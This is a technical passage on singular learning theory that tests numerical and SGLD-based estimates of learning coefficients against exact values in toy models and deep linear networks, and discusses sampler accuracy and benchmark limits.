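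It is therefore safer to test a specific answer than to infer one from the fit. A hand calculation by blow-ups also gives the ratios above the minimum, which indicate how slow the convergence may be. For two tanh units with a zero truth, the charts had ratios 2/3 and 3/4. These again differ by 1/12, so we should expect similarly slow convergence unless the second pole cancels.

### The cost of small ε

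Random sampling takes about $1/V(\varepsilon)$ draws per hit, where a hit is a draw that lands in the region $K < \varepsilon$. With 100 hits at the smaller $\varepsilon$, the slope over one decade has a standard error of about 0.04, which is barely small enough to tell 2/3 from 3/4. The table gives the number of draws per hit. The regular models have $K = \frac12\|w\|^2$. They and Example 3.18 have a uniform prior on a box where each parameter runs from $-1$ to $1$.

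| Model | Parameters | $\lambda$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2b^2$ on the unit square | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 18 | 126 |
| Watanabe's Example 3.18 | 3 | 3/4 | 27 | 780 | 24,000 |
| Regular | 2 | 1 | 64 | 6,400 | 640,000 |
| Regular | 6 | 3 | $1.5\times10^6$ | $1.5\times10^{12}$ | $1.5\times10^{18}$ |

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the regions $K < \varepsilon$ of a regular model as ellipsoids with volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which explains the last two rows. At a hundred million draws per second, a single hit for the six-parameter model at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ takes more than four hours. The number of draws needed grows like $\varepsilon^{-\lambda}$, up to logarithmic factors, so singular models need fewer draws to check.

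A uniform grid needs spacing smaller than about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in every direction, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ points even when $\lambda$ is small. A grid that is too coarse can also give a false result. Suppose $K = a^2b^2$ and the grid has 1,000 points per side, including points on the axes, where $K = 0$. For very small $\varepsilon$, the only grid points with $K < \varepsilon$ are the 1,999 on the axes, so the estimated volume stops falling and the slope drops to zero.

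The volume formula can be used directly for the toy models, as the table shows, and the exercises rely on this. *Singular learning theory* calls direct use of the formula "completely intractable" in practice in a footnote, which is right for networks of realistic size, where people use high-dimensional samplers instead. When $K$ is comparable to a polynomial in two parameters with rational coefficients, no numerical estimate is necessary. The exact algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues took 0.05 seconds on their smallest example, including the time to expand the polynomial.

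### A true parameter near a singularity

The cubic normal model with $w_0 = 0.1$ behaved as if $\lambda$ were 1/6 at large $\varepsilon$ and 1/2 at small $\varepsilon$, with the changeover at $5\times10^{-7}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the slope of $\log V$ overshoots 1/2 before settling there, averaging 0.57 over the two decades around the changeover, from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$. The slope overshoots further in the third check.

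| $t$ | $10^4$ | $10^5$ | $10^6$ | $10^7$ | $10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]$ for $w_0 = 0.1$ | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.461 | 0.666 | 0.506 |

The high value at $t = 10^7$ comes from parameters near $w = 0$. They don't fit perfectly, since $K = 5\times10^{-7}$ there, but $K$ is so flat around this point that they still hold a few percent of the weight. Their values of $tK$, about 5, raise an average that would otherwise be near 1/2. Anyone who stopped at $t = 10^7$ would report 2/3, which is a plausible learning coefficient but not the correct one for either regime.

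One of Furman's exercises asks for the free energy of this model at sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. Over that range, the coefficient of $\log n$ is close to 1/6, the value for the singular case, and the results give no sign that its limit is 1/2. We can detect this problem by repeating the check with $w_0 = 0$ and with a large $w_0$, and seeing which of the two the original result matches at each $t$.

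*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon report, argues that truly singular networks are idealisations that never occur in practice, so what matters is the coefficient's value at a small but finite temperature. The cubic model supports the emphasis on finite temperature, because its limiting coefficient is a poor guide to its behaviour with fewer than a million samples. But the claim that truly singular networks never occur is too strong. In the regression $y = abx$, the loss depends only on $ab$ for every dataset, however noisy, so the best parameters always form a curve.

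### K and its estimate from data

The checks so far use the exact $K$, which requires knowing the true distribution. From data we can compute only the average loss $L_n(w)$. At any fixed $w$ its expected value is $K(w)$ plus a constant, but this doesn't mean the regions where $L_n$ is near its minimum have the same shape as those where $K$ is small. Furman asks learners to replace $K$ by $L_n-\min L_n$ in the volume calculation and explain what changes at small $\varepsilon$.

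For the cubic model with a true mean of zero, we can answer this exactly. Expanding the square around the sample mean $\bar X$ gives

$$L_n(w)-\min L_n = \tfrac12\,(w^3-\bar X)^2 .$$

This is the divergence for a true mean of $\bar X$ instead of zero. Since $\bar X$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, the data move the minimum off the singularity, and the slope changes near $\varepsilon = 1/(2n)$. With 1,000 samples, the slope is close to 1/6 well above $\varepsilon = 5\times10^{-4}$ and close to 1/2 well below it. The slope at very small $\varepsilon$ is therefore the coefficient of a regular model, and more computing time makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

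The same happens with the third check. If $\bar X$ is exactly $1/\sqrt n$ and $L_n-\min L_n$ replaces $K$, the result at $t = n$ is 0.46 for every $n$. At $t = n/\log n$ with 1,000 samples, the result is 0.21, much closer to 1/6. Watanabe used averages at this temperature to estimate the coefficient without knowing the true distribution. We know the true distribution for a toy model, so we can integrate $K$ itself at any $t$ the grid can handle.

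### The Padé method

Before these temperature-based estimates, *Estimation of Poles of Zeta Function in Learning Theory Using Padé Approximation* (Iriguchi and Watanabe, 2007) proposed finding the largest pole of the zeta function numerically, to avoid blow-ups, which are hard for complex models. A Padé approximation replaces a function by a ratio of two polynomials. The zeros of the denominator approximate the function's poles, including poles outside the region where we can compute the function directly. Iriguchi and Watanabe reported that the method was effective in their experiments.

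A simplified version, which interpolates instead of matching a power series, shows why the idea is attractive. For real $z \ge 0$, $\zeta(z)$ is just the average of $K^z$ under the prior. For $a^2b^2$ on the unit square, it equals 1, 1/9 and 1/25 at $z = 0$, 1 and 2. The reciprocals are 1, 9 and 25, and the quadratic through them is

$$4z^2+4z+1 = (2z+1)^2 .$$

The polynomial has a double root at $-1/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, and the calculation avoids the slowly varying logarithm. For $a^2b^4$, the reciprocals of the integrals are 1, 15 and 45, which are the values of $8z^2+6z+1$ at $z = 0, 1, 2$. This polynomial has roots $-1/4$ and $-1/2$, and the larger root gives $\lambda = 1/4$.

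These examples are exact because a monomial on the unit square has a rational zeta function. In general the zeta function has infinitely many poles, so a ratio of polynomials can only approximate it. Noise can obscure the multiplicity. A constant error of $10^{-4}$ in the quadratic for $a^2b^2$ splits the double root into two real roots 0.01 apart or a complex pair. Noise can also produce spurious poles, each with a zero of the numerator very close to it. The averages of $K$ and $K^2$ depend mostly on parameters that fit badly, so any information about the singularity has to come from extrapolation.

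### Which mistakes a check exposes

Checking a result in the original parameters reveals most errors in a change of variables. For $x^2+y^2$, leaving out the Jacobian factor gives 1/2, but the measured slope is 1 at every small $\varepsilon$. For $x^2+y^2+z^2$, using the complex threshold gives 1, but the measured slope is 3/2. The slope for $a^2b^2$ converges slowly, but a value of 0.35 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ that rises to 0.45 as $\varepsilon$ decreases is still hard to reconcile with 1/4.

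The check has to start from the model as originally written. If the hand calculation replaces tanh by its linear part and the program integrates the resulting $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)^2$, both give 1/2 instead of the correct 2/3. Similarly, a program that measures the volume where $ab < \varepsilon$ gives the threshold of $ab$, which is 1, instead of the learning coefficient, which is 1/2.

A box that misses the deciding point is harder to notice, because the numerical result can look perfect. Watanabe's Example 3.18,

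$$K = (ab+c)^2+3a^2b^4,$$

has a local coefficient of 1 at $(0,1,0)$ and a global coefficient of 3/4. Suppose someone computes the 1 by hand and checks it on the box with sides of length 1 centred at that point. For fixed $b$, the region $K < \varepsilon$ is an ellipse of area $\pi\varepsilon/(\sqrt3\,b^2)$ in the coordinates $a$ and $ab+c$. Integrating over $b$ from 1/2 to 3/2 gives

$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{4\pi}{3\sqrt3}\,\varepsilon,$$

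so the slope is exactly 1 for all small $\varepsilon$. On the larger box where every parameter runs from $-1$ to $1$, which contains the origin, the slope at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ is 0.741, close to the correct 3/4. Both calculations are accurate, and only the larger box tests the global coefficient.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* states that the local coefficient takes only finitely many values on the set of true parameters. Integrating over a few small boxes can therefore give all of these values, provided that each part of the set where $K$ behaves differently has at least one box. But choosing the boxes requires knowing the true parameters, so the check can also miss a component that the hand calculation overlooked.

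Integrating over a box that contains the point that determines the global coefficient can still give too high a value if the prior density there is low. The model with $K = (w+1)^2(w-1)^4$ has a global coefficient of 1/4, from $w = 1$. If the prior density is 100 times higher at $w = -1$, where the local coefficient is 1/2, then $t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]$ is 0.44 at $t = 10^4$ and 0.31 at $t = 10^8$. Separate boxes would already give about 1/2 around $w = -1$ and 1/4 around $w = 1$ at $t = 10^4$.

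## Using exact values to test estimators

Numerical integration is practical only for models with a few parameters. For larger models, people estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling, and they can test the sampling method on models whose coefficients are known.

### The sampling estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient at a parameter $w^*$, usually the end point of training, by

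$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n} .$$

The average is taken under the density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr).$$

This is the average $t\,\mathbb{E}_t[K]$ from the numerical checks, at $t = n\beta$, with the sample loss in place of $K$. A Gaussian factor of strength $\gamma$ centred at $w^*$ replaces the small box around the point.

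SGLD starts at $w^*$. Each step, with step size $\varepsilon$, adds $\varepsilon/2$ times a minibatch estimate of the gradient of the exponent, plus Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon$ in every parameter. The user discards the early steps and uses the mean loss over the rest as the average in the formula.

The pull itself lowers the estimate, and for a single parameter we can say by how much. If the loss above its minimum is $w^{2k}$ and $w^* = 0$, integration by parts gives

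$$t\,\mathbb{E}[w^{2k}] = \frac{1-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{2k} = \lambda\,\bigl(1-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\bigr).$$

For a million samples, $t$ is about 72,000. With $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about $7\times10^{-6}$, and the pull makes no practical difference. The pull matters when the loss is so flat that $w$ can move a distance comparable to $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

A Gaussian is also positive everywhere, so the pull never fully excludes other true parameters. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the estimator's limit is the local coefficient, under conditions on $\gamma$ that they do not specify. The example $K = (w+1)^2(w-1)^4$ shows why some condition is necessary. At $w^* = -1$ the local coefficient is 1/2, but with $\gamma = 1$, the exact $K$ and a million samples, about 86% of the density lies near the other true parameter, $w = 1$, and the exact average is 0.28. An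 SGLD chain would still return about 1/2, the right local value, but only because it fails to sample the whole density. It never crosses from one point to the other, since $tK$ rises to about 100,000 between them.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Suppose $n\beta(L_n - L_n(w^*))$ is half the sum of squares of a million independent parameters, scaled so that each has variance 1 once the sampler has settled. The correct estimate is then 500,000. If every chain stops when the variances have reached only 1/2, a single draw gives 250,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 350. Repeated runs would agree to within about 0.1%, even though each estimate would be about half the correct value.

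Furman and Lau similarly pointed out that the first version of the method had recovered known values only in two-dimensional toy models. For models of about two million parameters, its estimates had varied little between runs, which doesn't establish that they were accurate.

Agreement between different samplers is better evidence. In a small ReLU network, SGLD gave almost the same estimates as a slower method that uses the full dataset for every gradient and corrects for numerical error. This held for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples, so using minibatches barely changed the estimates there. But both methods started at the same parameter and used the same step size and temperature, so they could share errors caused by those choices. When $\lambda$ is known, we can measure the error, including its sign, and see how it changes with the model.

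### Linear networks with up to 100 million parameters

Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks made such a test possible for large models. Furman and Lau reported the test in 2024, and it is also the main accuracy test in the paper by Lau and colleagues. The networks had random depths and widths, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each weight matrix then had a 50% chance of being replaced by one of random rank. The inputs were uniform between $-10$ and $10$, and the outputs were those of the true network, without noise.

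| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Step size | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 93 |
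| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 50,000 | 54 |

Every run used $\gamma = 1$ and 100,000 or a million examples, and kept only the last tenth of the chain. The estimates follow the line of equality when plotted against the theoretical values, across the whole range of sizes. They still do when the chain starts from a parameter found by training instead of the true one. The counts in the table exclude the chains that diverged.

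This test is easier than a real application because the outputs are noiseless, so the true parameter is an exact minimum of the sample loss. Noise in the data can move the minimum off the singularity, as it did in the cubic normal model.

There is also a mismatch in the reference value. The formula gives the global coefficient, while the estimator measures the local one at a random true parameter. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't expect the values to differ much. We can work out an example. Take two $100\times100$ weight matrices, one invertible and the other of rank 50. Near this point the product can move in every direction, so $K$ is comparable to a sum of 10,000 squares and the local coefficient is 5,000. The true rank is 50, for which the formula gives

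$$\frac{50\cdot150}{2}+\frac{3\cdot50^2}{8} = 4687.5 .$$

A perfect local estimate would therefore look 6.7% too high. This difference is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot that covers several orders of magnitude.

### A benchmark with local reference values

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, remove most of this mismatch by choosing true parameters whose local coefficient they can calculate. All layers of a network have the same width $d$, and the training outputs include noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland use two kinds of true parameter.

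- At a "special" parameter, every weight matrix has the same rank $r$ as the true function. Such a point attains the global minimum, so Aoyagi's formula applies. These networks have from 100,000 to 100 million parameters.
- At a "generic" parameter, the matrices have different random ranks. The local coefficient comes from a search over the possible ranks of all partial products of the matrices. The search becomes too slow for large networks, so these have at most about 10,000 parameters.

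For networks with more than one hidden layer, the generic values rely on Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's unproved expectation that the local coefficient is half the local codimension.

The benchmark compares five samplers. One is plain SGLD, and two are adaptive versions of it that rescale each parameter's steps using its recent gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the parameters momentum, and SGNHT also adjusts the friction as it runs. Each estimate comes from one chain of 50,000 steps with a million examples.

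Every sampler had some step size at which its average error on the special parameters was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks, most clearly at a million parameters and above. The RMSProp version's failures are also easy to notice without knowing the true value, because when its step size is too large, it returns values far above $d/2$ (where $d$ is now the number of parameters) or no number at all.

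Comparing special and generic points on the smaller networks ranked the samplers differently. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the learning coefficient at special ones, and raising its step size mostly caused more failures. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at generic points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of point. Estimates from all five samplers varied more at special points, so testing at only one kind of point would have missed much of this.

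No existing convergence theorem explains these successes. For $N$ weight matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when $N \ge 2$. The standard theorems for SGLD exclude such growth. The estimator's theory also assumes a bounded parameter region, which the Gaussian pull doesn't provide. Hitchcock and Hoogland say it is an open question what region the chains effectively explore, and the two-point example above depends on that region.

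### Two parameters and many layers

The estimates were much worse in a third test, which took its exact values from the exact algorithm for two-parameter models. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran SGLD on their networks with repeated weights, starting at the origin, with $\gamma = 1$, step size $10^{-5}$ and five chains of 10,000 steps. The table gives each estimate and how far it falls below the exact value.

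| Activation degree | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.154 (38.4%) | 0.038 (64.5%) | 0.014 (72.0%) | 0.006 (75.2%) |
| 3 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.081 (56.8%) | 0.025 (56.7%) | 0.007 (62.7%) | failed |
| 4 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 0.093 (38.0%) | 0.019 (46.8%) | failed | failed |

Every estimate is too low. The entries in the first column count as one result, because a one-layer network never applies its activation function. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues caution that they used only one fixed set of sampler settings, and such estimates are sensitive to those settings.

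Those settings suggest that the error arises because the chains are too short. The noise has variance $10^{-5}$ per step, so in 10,000 steps it alone moves a parameter about $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ from its starting point. By the scaling argument for these networks, the region that matters for activation degree 2 extends to about $x = (n\beta)^{-1/(4N)}$, with $N = 1, 3, 7, 15, 31$ for one to five layers. At $n\beta = 10^4$, these distances are 0.10, 0.46, 0.72, 0.86 and 0.93. A chain can cross the first region in about 1,000 steps, but with two or more layers it has too little time to explore the whole region. If this is the main cause, longer chains should reduce the error.

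Longer chains would probably not remove it, because the other approximations also break down at five layers, where the loss near the origin behaves like $x^{124}$ along the flattest direction. For a single parameter with this loss, $\gamma = 1$ and $n\beta = 10^4$, the formula for the Gaussian pull gives an estimate about a quarter too low even with perfect sampling. The exact value 3/124 also describes the limit in which only parameters very close to the origin matter, and confining $x$ to within 0.1 of the origin would require $n\beta = 10^{124}$.

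The table therefore combines the sampler's error with the error of the formula it approximates. With two parameters, we can separate them by integrating the same density on a grid, with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to get the number that a perfect sampler would return. This number differs from the SGLD estimate by the sampler's error, and from $\lambda$ because of the temperature and the pull.

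### What agreement supports

The results from linear networks show that the estimator can be accurate in models with millions of parameters, which was far from obvious. How strongly they support its accuracy in other networks depends on which errors the test could have detected.

**Linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy.** Their learning coefficient is always half the codimension of the set of true parameters, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. At a smooth point of that set, a method could get the right answer without any sampling by counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian and dividing by two. Points where several components of the set meet are a harder test, because the Hessian count is too low there. But no linear network has a true parameter like those of $a^2b^4$, where the solution set is smooth and the coefficient is below half its codimension. The Hessian count also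 fails for two tanh units with a zero truth. Where both input weights are zero and the output weights are not, it gives 1/2, but the local coefficient is 2/3.

**Tuning the step size can make an estimate match the exact value.** A step size that is too small leaves the chain short of equilibrium and gives a low estimate, while one that is too large adds numerical error and gives a high one. Some step size in between usually gives zero average error, even for a poor sampler. The comparison of special and generic points used the step size with the best average accuracy for each sampler, which can be found only by using the known values.

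This objection applies less to the large test by Lau and colleagues, because they used the same settings for up to 100 networks with different coefficients. A single step size can correct a bias the networks share, but it can't be tuned to match each coefficient separately. They also recommend tuning by signs that don't involve $\lambda$. The loss along the chain should have stopped rising, and an acceptance probability, which measures numerical error, should average between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their appendix has the advice for values outside this range backwards. If the probability is too low, the steps should be smaller.) But they based these recommendations largely on their experience with linear networks. A stricter test would fix the tuning rules on linear networks, then apply them unchanged to a different family of models with known coefficients.

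In applications, the exact learning coefficient is usually unknown, so it can't guide the choice of estimator settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tunes its settings for numerical stability in five experiments, with step sizes from $10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$ and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. The two-parameter networks suggest that a stable chain can still be too short.

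**The reference value may belong to a different point from the one being tested.** In the linear example with one invertible matrix, a biased estimator that returned 4,687.5 would appear perfect, and an unbiased one would appear wrong. Calculating the local coefficient, as the newer benchmark does, fixes this.

**Multiplicity corrections are hard to see in large models.** A multiplicity above 1 lowers the average at finite $n$ by roughly $(m-1)/\log(n\beta)$. For $a^2b^2$ at a million samples, the exact average is 0.424 instead of 0.5, so an estimator that returned 0.5 would be making a compensating error. For eight $100\times100$ matrices with a zero truth, Aoyagi's formula gives $\lambda = 2{,}813$ and $m = 17$. The correction is then about $16/11.2 = 1.4$, or 0.05% of $\lambda$, which is too small for a plot of large linear networks to show whether an estimator handles it correctly.

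This is also relevant to the low SGLD estimates at special parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that these points have a multiplicity $m$ above 1, which is true unless the number of weight matrices divides $d-r$. (Two $2\times2$ matrices with a zero truth have $m = 1$.) But the networks in that comparison have at most five layers, so $m$ is at most 7, which is too small to explain a visible bias except in the smallest networks. The other samplers didn't show the bias at the same kind of point and the same temperature, so SGLD is probably the cause.

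The effect of random variation in the data shrinks in the same way. In Lau and colleagues' expansion, a random term changes the estimate by a fraction of up to about $1/\sqrt{2\lambda\log n}$. At a million samples, this is 22% for $\lambda = 3/4$ and 0.3% for $\lambda = 5{,}000$. A single estimate for a toy model can therefore be off by a fifth even when the sampler works correctly, so tests on small models need many datasets or the exact $K$.

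### Order as a weaker target

Many applications need only the order of the coefficients, for example to tell whether a network became more or less degenerate during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland measure ordering accuracy as the share of network pairs whose estimates are in the same order as their true coefficients. The adaptive samplers again did well over a wider range of step sizes in the larger models, and they began to order networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Furman and Lau tracked a linear network whose rank increased in stages during training, and the estimated coefficient rose each time the loss dropped to a new level.

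By the same measure, the two-parameter networks are mostly ranked correctly. The table's ten distinct estimates form 45 pairs, and 42 of these are in the right order despite errors of up to 75%. A consistent bias has little effect on the ranking of models whose coefficients differ greatly, and most pairs here are easy to order because the true values span a factor of 40. In seven pairs, the larger true value is less than 1.5 times the smaller. Three of those seven are in the wrong order, and all three compare networks with different activation degrees. A high overall share of correct pairs is therefore weak evidence that a change of 20% or 30% in an estimate is meaningful, particularly when the model's geometry also changes.

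### Small nonlinear models as further tests

Furman and Lau limit their conclusion to linear networks with proper tuning. They say the estimator can't be tested on nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive more exact values. That is true of deep networks, but exact coefficients are already known for some shallow ones. For example, there is an exact formula for tanh networks with one input and any number of hidden units when the true function is zero.

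The smallest of these networks make the best tests. With a million samples, the input weights that matter are of size $(n\beta)^{-1/6} \approx 0.15$ for two units. For 100 units they are about 0.77, and the limit is again a poor approximation. The two-unit model also provides two values to test against, since the local coefficient is 2/3 where both input weights are zero and 1 at every other true parameter.

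*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) takes a similar approach with simpler functions, $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$. It runs the chains with exact gradients and adds a constant and random noise to the observed loss, to separate errors in evaluating the loss from errors caused by minibatches. It sets $t = 10^4$, where the exact average for $u^2v^2$ on the unit square is 0.411. A sampler on that square should reproduce this value, and only an estimator that also corrects for the logarithm should return 1/2.
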